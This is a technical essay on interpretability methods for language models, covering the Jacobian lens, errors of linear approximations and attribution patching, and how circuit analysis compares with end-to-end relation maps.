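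They also propose a family of lenses tuned to different frequencies. If a response alternates between 3 and −3 from token to token, an ordinary average cancels it, but flipping the sign at every second token before averaging recovers its full size. More generally, the ω-J-lens multiplies the response at lag τ by e^(−iωτ), which picks out responses that rotate by an angle ω per token. In the toy task, each variable had the most weight in lenses tuned close to its rotation, although the reported results come from one seed. They suggest that such lenses could separate quickly changing information, such as syntax, from slowly changing information, such as a document's topic, but they haven't yet tested this on a language model.

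### Do language models have coherent directions?

Averaging is useful mainly when a model represents a concept, such as "basketball", similarly across prompts. The reviewer argues that a shared direction would be useful to the model because many parts of the network may need to write or read the concept, and sharing a direction avoids a separate arrangement for each pair. During training, updates from many prompts could reinforce a direction related to the output token, while more arbitrary directions cancel out. The lens could easily miss a concept that only one circuit writes and only one other reads, because such a concept doesn't need a shared direction.

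The reviewer notes that even a lens fitted on a single prompt performs respectably, which is some indirect evidence that the Jacobians in different texts have something in common. But averaging over a single 128-token prompt already includes thousands of pairs of positions, so much of the cancellation may happen within one text.

Murphy and Brostow measured how well J-lens vectors for 1,456 words agree across 23 language models from five families, on a scale where unrelated models score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Agreement rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64, which suggests that much of the agreement comes from them rather than from the Jacobians. In late layers, the mean Jacobian raises agreement above 0.64, which would be unlikely if averaging left mostly noise. At the first layer, it lowers agreement, which fits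 the lens's poor readouts there.

None of these results measures lag or context coherence directly. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* claims that lag coherence explains why the lens shows a concept when someone tells the model to concentrate on it during another task, since the concept is present at every position. But lag coherence concerns whether a change has the same effect at different distances, and a concept can be present throughout a text and still affect nearby and distant tokens differently.

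### What averaging hides

Under both accounts, the lens can miss computations that depend on context. In the two-context example, a regression without context as an input also gives v₂ a slope of zero, because v₂'s effects of 3 and −3 are equally common. More data or a better fitting method wouldn't help, since no single matrix can represent both effects.

*JLD* averages squared sensitivities, which don't cancel. In the example, the average of JᵀJ is diag(1, 9), so v₂ now ranks first, but the signs of its effects are lost. Fitting a separate matrix for each kind of context would also preserve the signs, if we knew how to sort the contexts.

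Losing context-dependent effects may sometimes help the lens. When a model reads "Mars", the question determines whether later layers retrieve its colour, its moons or its distance from the Sun. Each of those effects is strong in a few contexts and weak in most, so it shrinks in the average, while the tendency to mention Mars itself is more consistent. This could be one reason the J-lens shows "Mars" before "red".

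A direction that survives averaging may also explain little of the variance in hidden states. Suppose the states have a variance of 0.01 along v₁ and 1 along v₂. The mean Jacobian still selects v₁, which explains about 1% of the variance. If we swap the two variances, v₁ explains about 99%, but the Jacobians don't change. The same is true of the regression account, because a slope measures the change in output per unit of input, however much the input varies.

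*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* notes that its theory is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-space explains at most about 10% of the variance in hidden states. The theory would be equally consistent with 90%, so the finding is not evidence for it.

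## How far from its fitting point does a linear map hold?

Even within a single prompt, replacing one musician with another can move the source far from the state where we computed the Jacobian, so we need to know how quickly the error grows and in which directions.

### The second-order error

Take a single output number M, such as one token's logit, as a function of the hidden state. Taylor's theorem gives

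M(s₀ + δ) = M(s₀) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where g is the gradient at s₀ and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A linear map keeps only the first two terms, so its leading error is ½ δᵀHδ. If H changes by at most L per unit of distance along the path, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6. A target with 4,096 entries has 4,096 Hessians, one for each entry.

Several parts of a transformer can make these errors large. Attention weights change steadily with the scores when the weights are around one half but level off near 0 and 1, so a map fitted on the level part underestimates the change on the steep part. A ReLU's second derivative is zero on both sides of its switching point, so H does not indicate that a slightly larger step will turn the unit on or off. Smooth gates such as SiLU spread the switch over a range of inputs.

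Because of normalisation, the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the length of the hidden state. If we add a perpendicular step of length t to a state of length one, the linear prediction for the normalised state's component along the step is t, but the true value is t/√(1 + t²). The prediction is 0.5% too high at t = 0.1 and 41% too high at t = 1.

Composition over layers can amplify the curvature. For a block f followed by a block g, in one dimension,

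(g∘f)″ = g″ · (f′)² + g′ · f″.

Composing two blocks multiplies the later block's curvature by the square of the earlier block's slope, so if the early layers stretch a direction threefold, the later curvature along it is multiplied by nine. In the two-block tanh example, the second block contributes two thirds of the total curvature at 0.5, although its own curvature is slightly smaller than the first block's.

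### Measuring the usable range

The most direct way to find the range is to move the source in steps and run the model each time. For a direction u and a step t, the relative error is

‖F(s₀ + tu) − F(s₀) − tWu‖ / ‖F(s₀ + tu) − F(s₀)‖.

A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1. The usable range in direction u is the largest t up to which the error stays below some tolerance. Sweeping over t takes little compute, since one Jacobian–vector product gives Wu for all step sizes and each step size needs one forward pass.

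Adding a vector usually changes the length of the state as well as its direction. To separate the two, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the state a towards a direction d while keeping its length fixed:

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d⊥,

where d⊥ is a unit vector along the part of d perpendicular to a. A rotation of 30 degrees moves the state by about half its own length. When they measured the effect on the model's output probabilities, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. A range measured along one direction may therefore tell us little about another.

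### Attribution patching

Researchers have measured the error of linear approximations most thoroughly in attribution patching, a fast substitute for activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component it tests, and in *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion MLP neurons across the positions of a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

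Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect of each swap from a gradient:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · (gradient of the output at the old activation).

Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching each component separately. Nanda calculated that this is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for all the heads of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 positions. The estimate is a linear map with a single output number, and it can be compared with the true effect, which activation patching measures.

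Nanda tested it on GPT-2 Small with indirect object identification (IOI) prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poor for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream at a position. Nanda attributes the poor residual stream estimates largely to normalisation, whose derivative is zero along the state's own direction.

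This is discouraging for relation maps, because replacing one subject's hidden state with another's swaps the whole residual stream at that position. Accurate estimates for single heads are therefore weak evidence that an end-to-end map will be accurate over the same distance in prompt space.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to the connections between components. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates correlated only weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two. But a weak correlation also flattens a fitted line. If this was an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope and R² imply that the estimates and the true effects had almost the same spread. The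 overestimate is clearer for the outliers they examined individually, where the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value.

Even so, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits on two of three tasks better than an automated search based on activation patching. The ranking can be useful even when the estimates are far off in size, but not when they are all zero. Syed and colleagues point out that the gradient is zero whenever the output measure is the KL divergence from the unmodified run. The divergence is at its minimum at that run, so the first-order estimate is zero for every component.

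### A saturated softmax

A single attention weight can produce a similar failure. Suppose a head adds 10 times its attention weight on the subject token to the correct answer's logit. If only that token's key changes, the weight is a sigmoid function of z, the token's score minus the combined score of the others.

At z = 6, the weight is 0.9975. Swapping in a key from another prompt lowers z to −2 and the weight to 0.119, so the logit falls by 8.78. But the slope at z = 6 is 10 × 0.9975 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.025, so the linear estimate for a change of −8 is a fall of 0.20. Attribution patching would therefore rank this key as unimportant, although swapping it removes most of the head's contribution.

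The estimate's accuracy also depends on the direction of the swap. For a swap from z = −2 to z = 6, the estimated rise is 8.40, close to the true 8.78. This accuracy is partly luck, because the slope rises and then falls along the way.

Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly after the swap and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this gives the correct answer, −8.78. Applying the correction to all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes.

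They also found false negatives from cancellation. Suppose a component raises a logit by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. To reduce this, they repeated the backward pass with each layer's gradient set to zero in turn, then averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates. This helped most on single pairs of prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts and averaging over many pairs already removes much of it.

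### Correcting the estimate with curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, to the estimate. They compute Hδ without building H by differentiating the gradient once more along δ. They also use the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate as a warning score. In the softmax example, the score is about 4, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. But adding the term only changes the estimate from −0.20 to −0.98, because the curvature at z = 6 is nearly as small as the slope.

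For large swaps, one can divide the path into equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each one. With four steps, the estimate in the example is −9.49, within 8% of the true effect. Integrated gradients, a related method, averages the gradient at several points along the path. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a version of this method instead of plain attribution patching because it is more accurate.

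Zhang and Wang compared these methods on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
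| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the swap is too large for a second-order expansion, so the correction overshoots. Using several steps solves this problem.

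The results on facts are more worrying for relation maps. Across five models, the error was still between 32% and 64% after five steps. In Zhang and Wang's theory, the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps, so it should be 25 times smaller with five steps than with one. On Llama, the actual error fell only from 50.5% to 48.7%. The output may change so abruptly along the path that the smoothness assumption fails, or the error may have some other source. The experiments also replaced a word with a random token, which may be more disruptive than swapping one subject for another.

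Zhang and Wang also tested whether the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function could predict the error. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the activation function's (0.04), so for an MLP neuron, checking only the nearest nonlinearity would miss most of the error. This is consistent with Kramár and colleagues' result for queries and keys, which feed straight into a softmax that can saturate.

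### Flat regions and sharp transitions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last token's hidden states after the first layer in two prompts and moved from one to the other in a straight line. To look for abrupt changes, they recorded how far the final state had moved at 50 points along the line. If the map were affine, this distance would grow in proportion to the distance travelled along the line.

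In Qwen2-0.5B, the output changed approximately linearly when the prompts ended in similar words, such as "mist" and "dust". When they ended in "very" and "in", which lead to different predictions, the output barely changed at first, jumped, and then levelled off. Across 1,000 unrelated pairs of prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models. They were absent from untrained models and became sharper during training. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

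A Jacobian computed in a flat region misses the jump, as with the images that changed from yellow to red. The flat regions might also partly explain why relation maps underestimate the change from one subject to another. However, the jumps were less sharp when the researchers started from the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, and relation maps usually start from middle layers.

Counting how many gates switch would be a poor way to find the boundaries. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between two prompts, but the output typically showed only one jump. Most of the switches must therefore have little individual effect on the output, or largely cancel out.

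Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied the shape of the flat regions in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They rotated a state in layer 2 along each of two directions, and then along mixtures of them, until the second-to-last layer changed by a set amount. For an affine map, the points where the change reaches that amount form an ellipse. They fitted a more general curve with an exponent p, which equals 2 for an ellipse aligned with the two directions.

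p was about 2.3 for directions that represent concepts, such as the average difference between sentences about "he" and "she", and about 2 for random directions and principal components. The paper interprets this difference as a sign that the model suppresses noise but lets its own features through.

The departure from an ellipse is small. With p = 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than either direction alone. An affine map could also produce this extra distance for a particular pair of directions if its responses to them partly cancelled, so the consistent difference from the control directions is better evidence than any single pair.

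### Do the layers stretch the same directions?

If successive layers amplify the same directions, their combined Jacobian can be much simpler than a product of unrelated matrices. In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested whether layers do this. They took the leading singular vectors of one block's Jacobian, excluding the residual stream's identity matrix, and checked whether those vectors also diagonalise another block's Jacobian.

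In trained models, the Jacobians of different transformer blocks were approximately aligned, both across layers and across token positions. Alignment was weaker and less consistent for Jacobians that link different tokens. It was absent in untrained models and grew quickly early in training. Aubry and colleagues report that better-aligned models scored higher on benchmarks (R² = 0.72). But the misalignment measure in that comparison wasn't adjusted for the size of the Jacobians, so models whose blocks make smaller changes could have appeared better aligned for that reason.

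Alignment makes an end-to-end matrix easier to describe, but it doesn't extend the range over which the matrix is accurate and could even shorten it. If ten blocks each stretch the same direction by a factor of 1.2, together they stretch it by a factor of 6.2. The composition formula then multiplies the next block's curvature along that direction by the square of 6.2, or about 38. The strongest directions of a Jacobian are therefore sensible ones to test first.

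### Keeping the higher-order terms

A jet is a Taylor expansion cut off after a chosen order. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) uses jets to rewrite a model as a sum of paths from input to output plus an explicit remainder. A network with two blocks has four paths, which go through neither block, only the first, only the second, or both. A network with L blocks has 2^L paths, so researchers select a few.

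The method expands each nonlinear step around each of its input terms separately, then combines the expansions with weights that sum to one. Suppose a ReLU receives 3 from one path and −1 from another. The inputs sum to 2, so the ReLU outputs 2. A first-order expansion around 3 gives 3 − 1 = 2, which is exact, while an expansion around −1 gives 0. With equal weights, the estimate is 1 and the remainder is 1. Putting all the weight on the first expansion removes the remainder, but a different input may need different weights.

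Researchers choose the centres of the expansions, so the remainder doesn't necessarily vanish as the order increases. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to rewrite the computation rather than to approximate it as closely as possible.

The logit lens can be treated as a zeroth-order expansion of the model's final steps around an intermediate state. Adding the first-order term brought the lens's logits closer to the model's, with a cosine similarity of nearly 1 in some cases. But this term uses the difference between the intermediate state and the actual final state, so it can be computed only after the later layers have run. The high similarity therefore mainly shows that the final normalisation is close to linear over that distance, and it provides little evidence about the later layers themselves.

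It is good practice to report the remainder of any linear map. For a relation, this means publishing F(s) − Ws − b for new subjects along with the matrix, which would show whether the errors are random or push the answer in a consistent direction.

### Checks for a fitted map

A map should first predict the model's answers for inputs not used to fit it, including new wordings of the prompt. Researchers should also choose the layer, rank and scaling factor without using the test subjects, or the test score will be too high. Testing on new inputs is enough to rule out affine maps for relations such as companies and their CEOs.

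The map should also predict the effect of changes as large as the ones it will be used for. For a relation map, this means testing it over the full distance between two real subjects' states and reporting the error at several points between them. The average error over small random perturbations could be very low even if every path between subjects crosses a sharp transition.

The choice of output measure affects this test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that top-k accuracy misses large effects that don't cross a threshold, and that probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Faithfulness has the first problem because it counts only the top prediction. Also reporting the difference between two answers' logits would show how close the map came.

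When the map predicts an output, it should also beat simple baselines, such as a constant answer or the unchanged source state. When it predicts a change, its relative error should be below 1.

Edits need to be compared with random vectors of the same length, because a large enough edit in almost any direction will change the output. Directions drawn uniformly at random are a weak control, since real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use a stricter control, which averages the differences between 30 randomly paired real states. If an edit towards "guitar" works no better than a vector built this way, the map has not captured anything specific to instruments.

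## What do heads and MLPs show that an end-to-end map does not, and the reverse?

An end-to-end map can pass all of these tests and still not show which parts of the model compute the answer. Circuit analysis, which starts from those parts, has revealed steps in factual recall that a single matrix can't represent, but its results depend heavily on choices researchers make during the analysis.

### How researchers find a circuit

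To study how a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", we need a contrast prompt, such as "Cat Stevens plays the", which the model completes with "guitar". We also need a measure of the output. A common one is the logit of "trumpet" minus the logit of "guitar", which is positive for Davis and negative for Stevens.

The contrast prompt limits what the analysis can find. The next word in both of these prompts should be an instrument, so a head that detects this produces the same output in both runs, and swapping that output between them has no effect. To find that head, we would need a contrast prompt such as "Miles Davis lives in".

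Next, we patch every head and MLP. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Noising puts an activation from the contrast run into the original run to test whether the component is necessary for the answer. Denoising puts an activation from the original run into the contrast run to test whether the component is enough to restore the answer. The results can differ. For example, if two heads both copy "trumpet" and either would be enough, noising one has little effect, but denoising either one restores the answer.

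Some researchers replace activations with zeros or random noise instead of values from a contrast run. Ferrando and colleagues warn that this can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, which makes the results less trustworthy.

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so it doesn't show which later components pass the effect on. Researchers can test this by patching individual connections. Since the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, they can replace one component's output in the input to a single later component and leave it unchanged everywhere else. Path patching does the same for a chain of connections. In a one-layer transformer, for example, it separates a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through the MLP.

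Finally, we keep the most important connections, hold everything else at its values from the contrast run, and check whether the circuit still works. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score this as

(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component has its contrast value. If the full model scores 5, the empty circuit −5 and our circuit 3, the result is 8/10 = 0.8. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that work against the answer. The circuit literature calls this score faithfulness, but it differs from the faithfulness of a relation map, which counts matching top predictions.

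People still have to work out what each part does, for example by checking where a head attends and which tokens its output promotes. The best-known automated search, ACDC, removes connections one by one if they have little effect, but it does not interpret the parts that remain.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP, for a total of 1,056 components. Patching each component at one token position takes 1,056 forward passes per pair of prompts, compared with 4,096 backward passes for a full Jacobian. But the components have more than half a million direct connections, so researchers usually estimate the effects of these connections with attribution patching, despite the errors described in the previous section.

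### The Jacobian as a sum over paths

Circuits and end-to-end maps have an exact mathematical link. Each block's Jacobian is I + A, where I comes from the residual stream and A is the Jacobian of the part the block adds. For two blocks, the end-to-end Jacobian is

(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁.

In the example with two tanh blocks, this is

2.581 = 1 + 0.786 + 0.445 + 0.350.

The 1 comes from the path that skips both blocks, 0.786 and 0.445 come from the paths through one block each, and 0.350 comes from the path through both. An end-to-end map gives the sum of these terms, while a circuit is an attempt to identify the ones that matter.

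Elhage and colleagues apply the same expansion to the weights of small transformers without MLPs. If we hold the attention weights at their observed values, the expansion is exact for changes of any size. A one-layer model then has a direct path from embedding to unembedding and one path through each head. The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can encode little more than which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A head's path can also use an earlier token.

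With two layers, some paths go through two heads, and each such pair acts like an additional "virtual" head. If M₁ and M₂ are the matrices of the earlier and later heads, Elhage and colleagues measure how strongly the heads compose with the ratio ‖M₂M₁‖ / (‖M₂‖ ‖M₁‖). This ratio is zero if the later head reads none of what the earlier one writes.

Each layer with H heads and an MLP multiplies the number of paths by 2(H + 1). GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, therefore has 26¹² paths, or about 95 quadrillion, even before we distinguish between token positions. Circuit analysis is only practical when a few of these paths account for most of the effect.

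The terms also differ from what patching measures. The second block has a slope of 0.445 only when the first block is present. Removing the first block changes the second block's input from 0.962 to 0.5 and raises its slope to 0.786. Removing either block alone lowers the output from 1.707 to 0.962, a drop of 0.745. The two drops sum to 1.490, but removing both blocks lowers the output by only 1.207. So even in a model this simple, we can't add up the effects of separate ablations to get the effect of a whole circuit.

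### Factual recall by component and by matrix

Factual recall is a good test case because researchers have studied it in both ways. Meng and colleagues (2022) added noise to a subject's embeddings until the model stopped giving the correct answer, then restored clean activations one location at a time. Restoring MLP activations at the subject's last token was especially effective at recovering the answer. Geva and colleagues (2023) described a sequence in which early MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to its last-token state and later attention heads extract the requested one.

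Researchers have also tried to explain the lookup neuron by neuron, using Pythia 2.8B and 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They simplified it a lot. For athletes with two-token names, the first two attention layers bring the first name's embedding to the surname's position. Five MLP layers then turn the combination into a state from which a linear classifier can read the sport.

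However, they couldn't explain how those five layers do this. One hypothesis was that the earliest layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, which the others then look up. If so, a classifier should learn nothing about the sport from the scrambled states, but its accuracy on new athletes improved steadily through these layers. After six or seven months of full-time work, the researchers suspected there was little more structure to find. No general rule predicts a sport from a name, so the layers may implement a large lookup table. This is plausible, although 1,500 facts are not many for studying layers of 10,000 neurons each.

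They recommend treating the lookup as a black box and studying how the model represents and uses the result. A relation map usually leaves out the lookup too, because its source is a hidden state from after it. If heads that copy an attribute to the last token do most of the remaining computation, the function from source to answer will be close to linear as long as those heads' attention stays fixed. This could be why Hernandez and colleagues' maps worked from middle layers but not from the initial embeddings.

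Chughtai and colleagues (2024) found that several mechanisms contribute additively to the answer. For example, some heads extract an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks about something else. Suppose "Michael Jordan" adds 3 to the logits of "basketball" and "Chicago", and "plays the sport of" adds 4 to every sport. "Basketball" then gets 7, "baseball" 4 and "Chicago" 3. An affine map can represent this because Ws can hold the subject's contribution and b can hold the relation's, which is the same for every subject. But we couldn't discover the separate mechanisms by looking at W and b.

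| Question | End-to-end map | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What function does the model compute? | A matrix and offset that predict answers for new subjects | Clear only once someone has interpreted the parts |
| Where does it happen? | Shows which layers and positions work as a source | Identifies heads, MLPs and connections |
| By what steps? | Not shown, unless we also fit maps to intermediate states | A sequence of steps, if few components matter |
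| For which inputs? | Those where the map passes tests on new examples | Prompts like those used in the search |
| At what cost? | 4,096 backward passes per prompt at a width of 4,096 | A forward pass per component, many more for connections, and human interpretation |

An end-to-end map helps in cases like the athlete study, because a matrix can predict what thousands of neurons do together even when nobody can explain them individually.

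### When other components compensate

Ablations can also understate a component's role. Suppose head A adds 4 to the logit for "trumpet", and head B normally adds nothing. If B adds 3 when we remove A, the logit falls by only 1, so A looks unimportant. Such compensation happens in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, where some heads copy the right name mainly when researchers have ablated the heads that usually do so.

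We can detect this by comparing the ablation effect with the head's direct contribution, which is the dot product of its output and the answer's unembedding vector. In the example, the direct contribution is 4 and the ablation effect is 1, so other components must have made up the remaining 3. Removing A and B together would also show the full effect of 4, but a large model has far too many groups of components to test them all.

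Fitting an end-to-end map involves no ablation, but the map's derivatives still include any compensation that occurs for small changes. If B's output falls by 0.75 whenever A's rises by 1, the net slope is 0.25. This slope correctly predicts the change in the logit, but it hides A's contribution, as the ablation did. If B responds only to large drops in A's output, the net slope is 1, and the map will overestimate the effect of an edit that reduces A's output to almost zero.

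Some circuit methods avoid the problem too. Ferrando and colleagues describe one that traces the flow of information through a single ordinary forward pass, without patching. But anyone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about backup heads, which only become active after an ablation, and neither this method nor a map fitted on ordinary runs would show them.

### How reproducible are circuits?

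Recent studies have tested whether circuit discovery gives consistent results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the prompts for three standard tasks 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap exceeds 0.8.

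A connection's importance varies between prompts even when it is measured exactly, which is part of the problem. In Méloux and colleagues' exact measurements on GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With attribution patching estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The settings also affect which circuit is found. On a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two configurations produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The reported overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only three connections. Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. The difference in size explains some of the mismatch, since the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

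Selecting connections turns small differences in score into large differences in the circuit. If the cutoff is 0.1, a connection whose score falls from 0.101 to 0.099 disappears from the circuit, while a mean Jacobian fitted on the same data would hardly change. This stability is an advantage of end-to-end maps, although a stable average can still hide opposite effects in different contexts.

Makou and colleagues argue that many different-looking circuits perform the same computation. In the task they studied, the model continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens are in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only for one frequency range also improved performance on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters,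 a core shared by the circuits for most ranges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

A control experiment by Makou and colleagues makes this more convincing. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and their method correctly detected that the rules used different components. However, their tests on Pythia could miss small differences in accuracy, and they did not examine differences between token positions.

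Such equivalence isn't guaranteed, though. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It also cites Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores depend heavily on seemingly minor choices about how to ablate the rest of the model. For example, many studies test a circuit while keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component. Makou and colleagues report that this can raise the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Much of a circuit's score can therefore come from connections that are missing from its diagram.

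A circuit with a high score can also combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as circuits found for each task alone. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the search on the mixed tasks had combined two mechanisms.

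The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on retrieving the eighth.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found an even sharper divide in GPT-2 Small. Their subject–verb agreement templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing less disruptive, with an average overlap of 0.799. But they didn't paraphrase the agreement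 task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts.

There is little corresponding evidence for end-to-end maps. Hernandez and colleagues found similar faithfulness for four wordings of one relation, which doesn't establish that maps are generally less sensitive to wording than circuits.

### Can two algorithms share one map?

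The main argument against end-to-end maps is that they can't distinguish algorithms that produce the same answers. Suppose one model finds a landmark's country in two steps, using a matrix A to get from the landmark to its city and a matrix B to get from the city to its country. Another model goes straight from landmark to country using the matrix C = BA. The two models have the same end-to-end map, so they give the same answer for every landmark.

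They respond differently to an intervention, though. If we replace "Paris" with "Rome" halfway through the computation for the Eiffel Tower, the first model outputs "Italy", but the second still outputs "France" because it doesn't use the city. This matters for editing a model's stored facts, since correcting a landmark's city would also change its country in the first model but not in the second.

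We could also fit maps to intermediate states. A map from the landmark to a middle layer might reveal the city, and swapping lens vectors there would test whether the model uses it. The Jacobian lens has recovered intermediate steps this way, for example in arithmetic. But this works only if we choose the right layer and can recognise the intermediate concept.

Another reply is that circuits don't guarantee a unique algorithm either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests this in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Even when interventions on the network had to match interventions on a proposed algorithm, several algorithms passed perfectly.

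These results come from toy networks, but they weaken the claim that a circuit identifies *the* mechanism. A circuit can still provide information that an end-to-end map does not. In the landmark example, patching the intermediate state distinguishes the two models, which no amount of testing on ordinary landmarks would do.

### Comparing lens vectors with the model's weights

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues take directions from the Jacobian lens, an averaged end-to-end map, and examine which MLPs and heads respond to them.

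The researchers fed each J-lens vector to the next layer's MLP and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. The ratio was about 1 in early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. For the output directions of individual neurons in the preceding layer, it stayed near 1 throughout. The researchers take this as a sign that MLPs preferentially amplify the concepts that the lens can read. They caution that an MLP's response also depends on whatever else is in the hidden state.

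Some of this amplification follows from how the vectors are constructed. A J-lens vector is an unembedding vector carried back through all later layers, including the MLP in question. Suppose that MLP has the Jacobian diag(2, 0), and the layers after it respond to the direction (1, 1). Carrying this direction back through the block gives (3, 1), which is closer to the direction the MLP amplifies. The MLP stretches a unit vector along (1, 1) by 1.41 and one along (3, 1) by 1.90, so we would expect a ratio above 1 even in a network with no special organisation, though probably not a ratio of 10.

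The match with earlier layers is better evidence, because the lens at a given layer uses only later layers. J-lens vectors also overlap with the output weights of the previous layer's MLP much more than random directions do. This overlap is strongest towards the end of the middle layers, while the overlap with the next MLP's input weights is strongest towards their start. Many neurons therefore seem to read these concepts soon after they appear, and more neurons write them as the model prepares its output.

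The researchers also checked whether each neuron's weights were closest to a J-lens vector or to another neuron's direction, using equal numbers of each. The share closest to a J-lens vector rose from about 15% in early layers to 60–65% in the middle ones. Chance is 50%, so the middle layers' preference for J-lens vectors is moderate.

They looked for attention heads whose matrix M strongly amplifies J-lens vectors and keeps them distinguishable, so that the head's output for "spider" still resembles "spider" more than other words. They selected the top 1% of middle-layer heads. As a control, they repeated the search after rotating all the lens vectors together, which preserves the angles between them. The heads selected for the rotated vectors did much worse on both criteria, so the result depends on the specific directions of the lens vectors.

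Across all heads, J-lens vectors aligned strongly with the weights that determine what a head copies and less strongly with those that determine where it attends. This suggests that the concepts in the lens move between tokens mainly through attention values. That interpretation fits the finding that the lens works about as well when researchers freeze the attention weights while fitting it.

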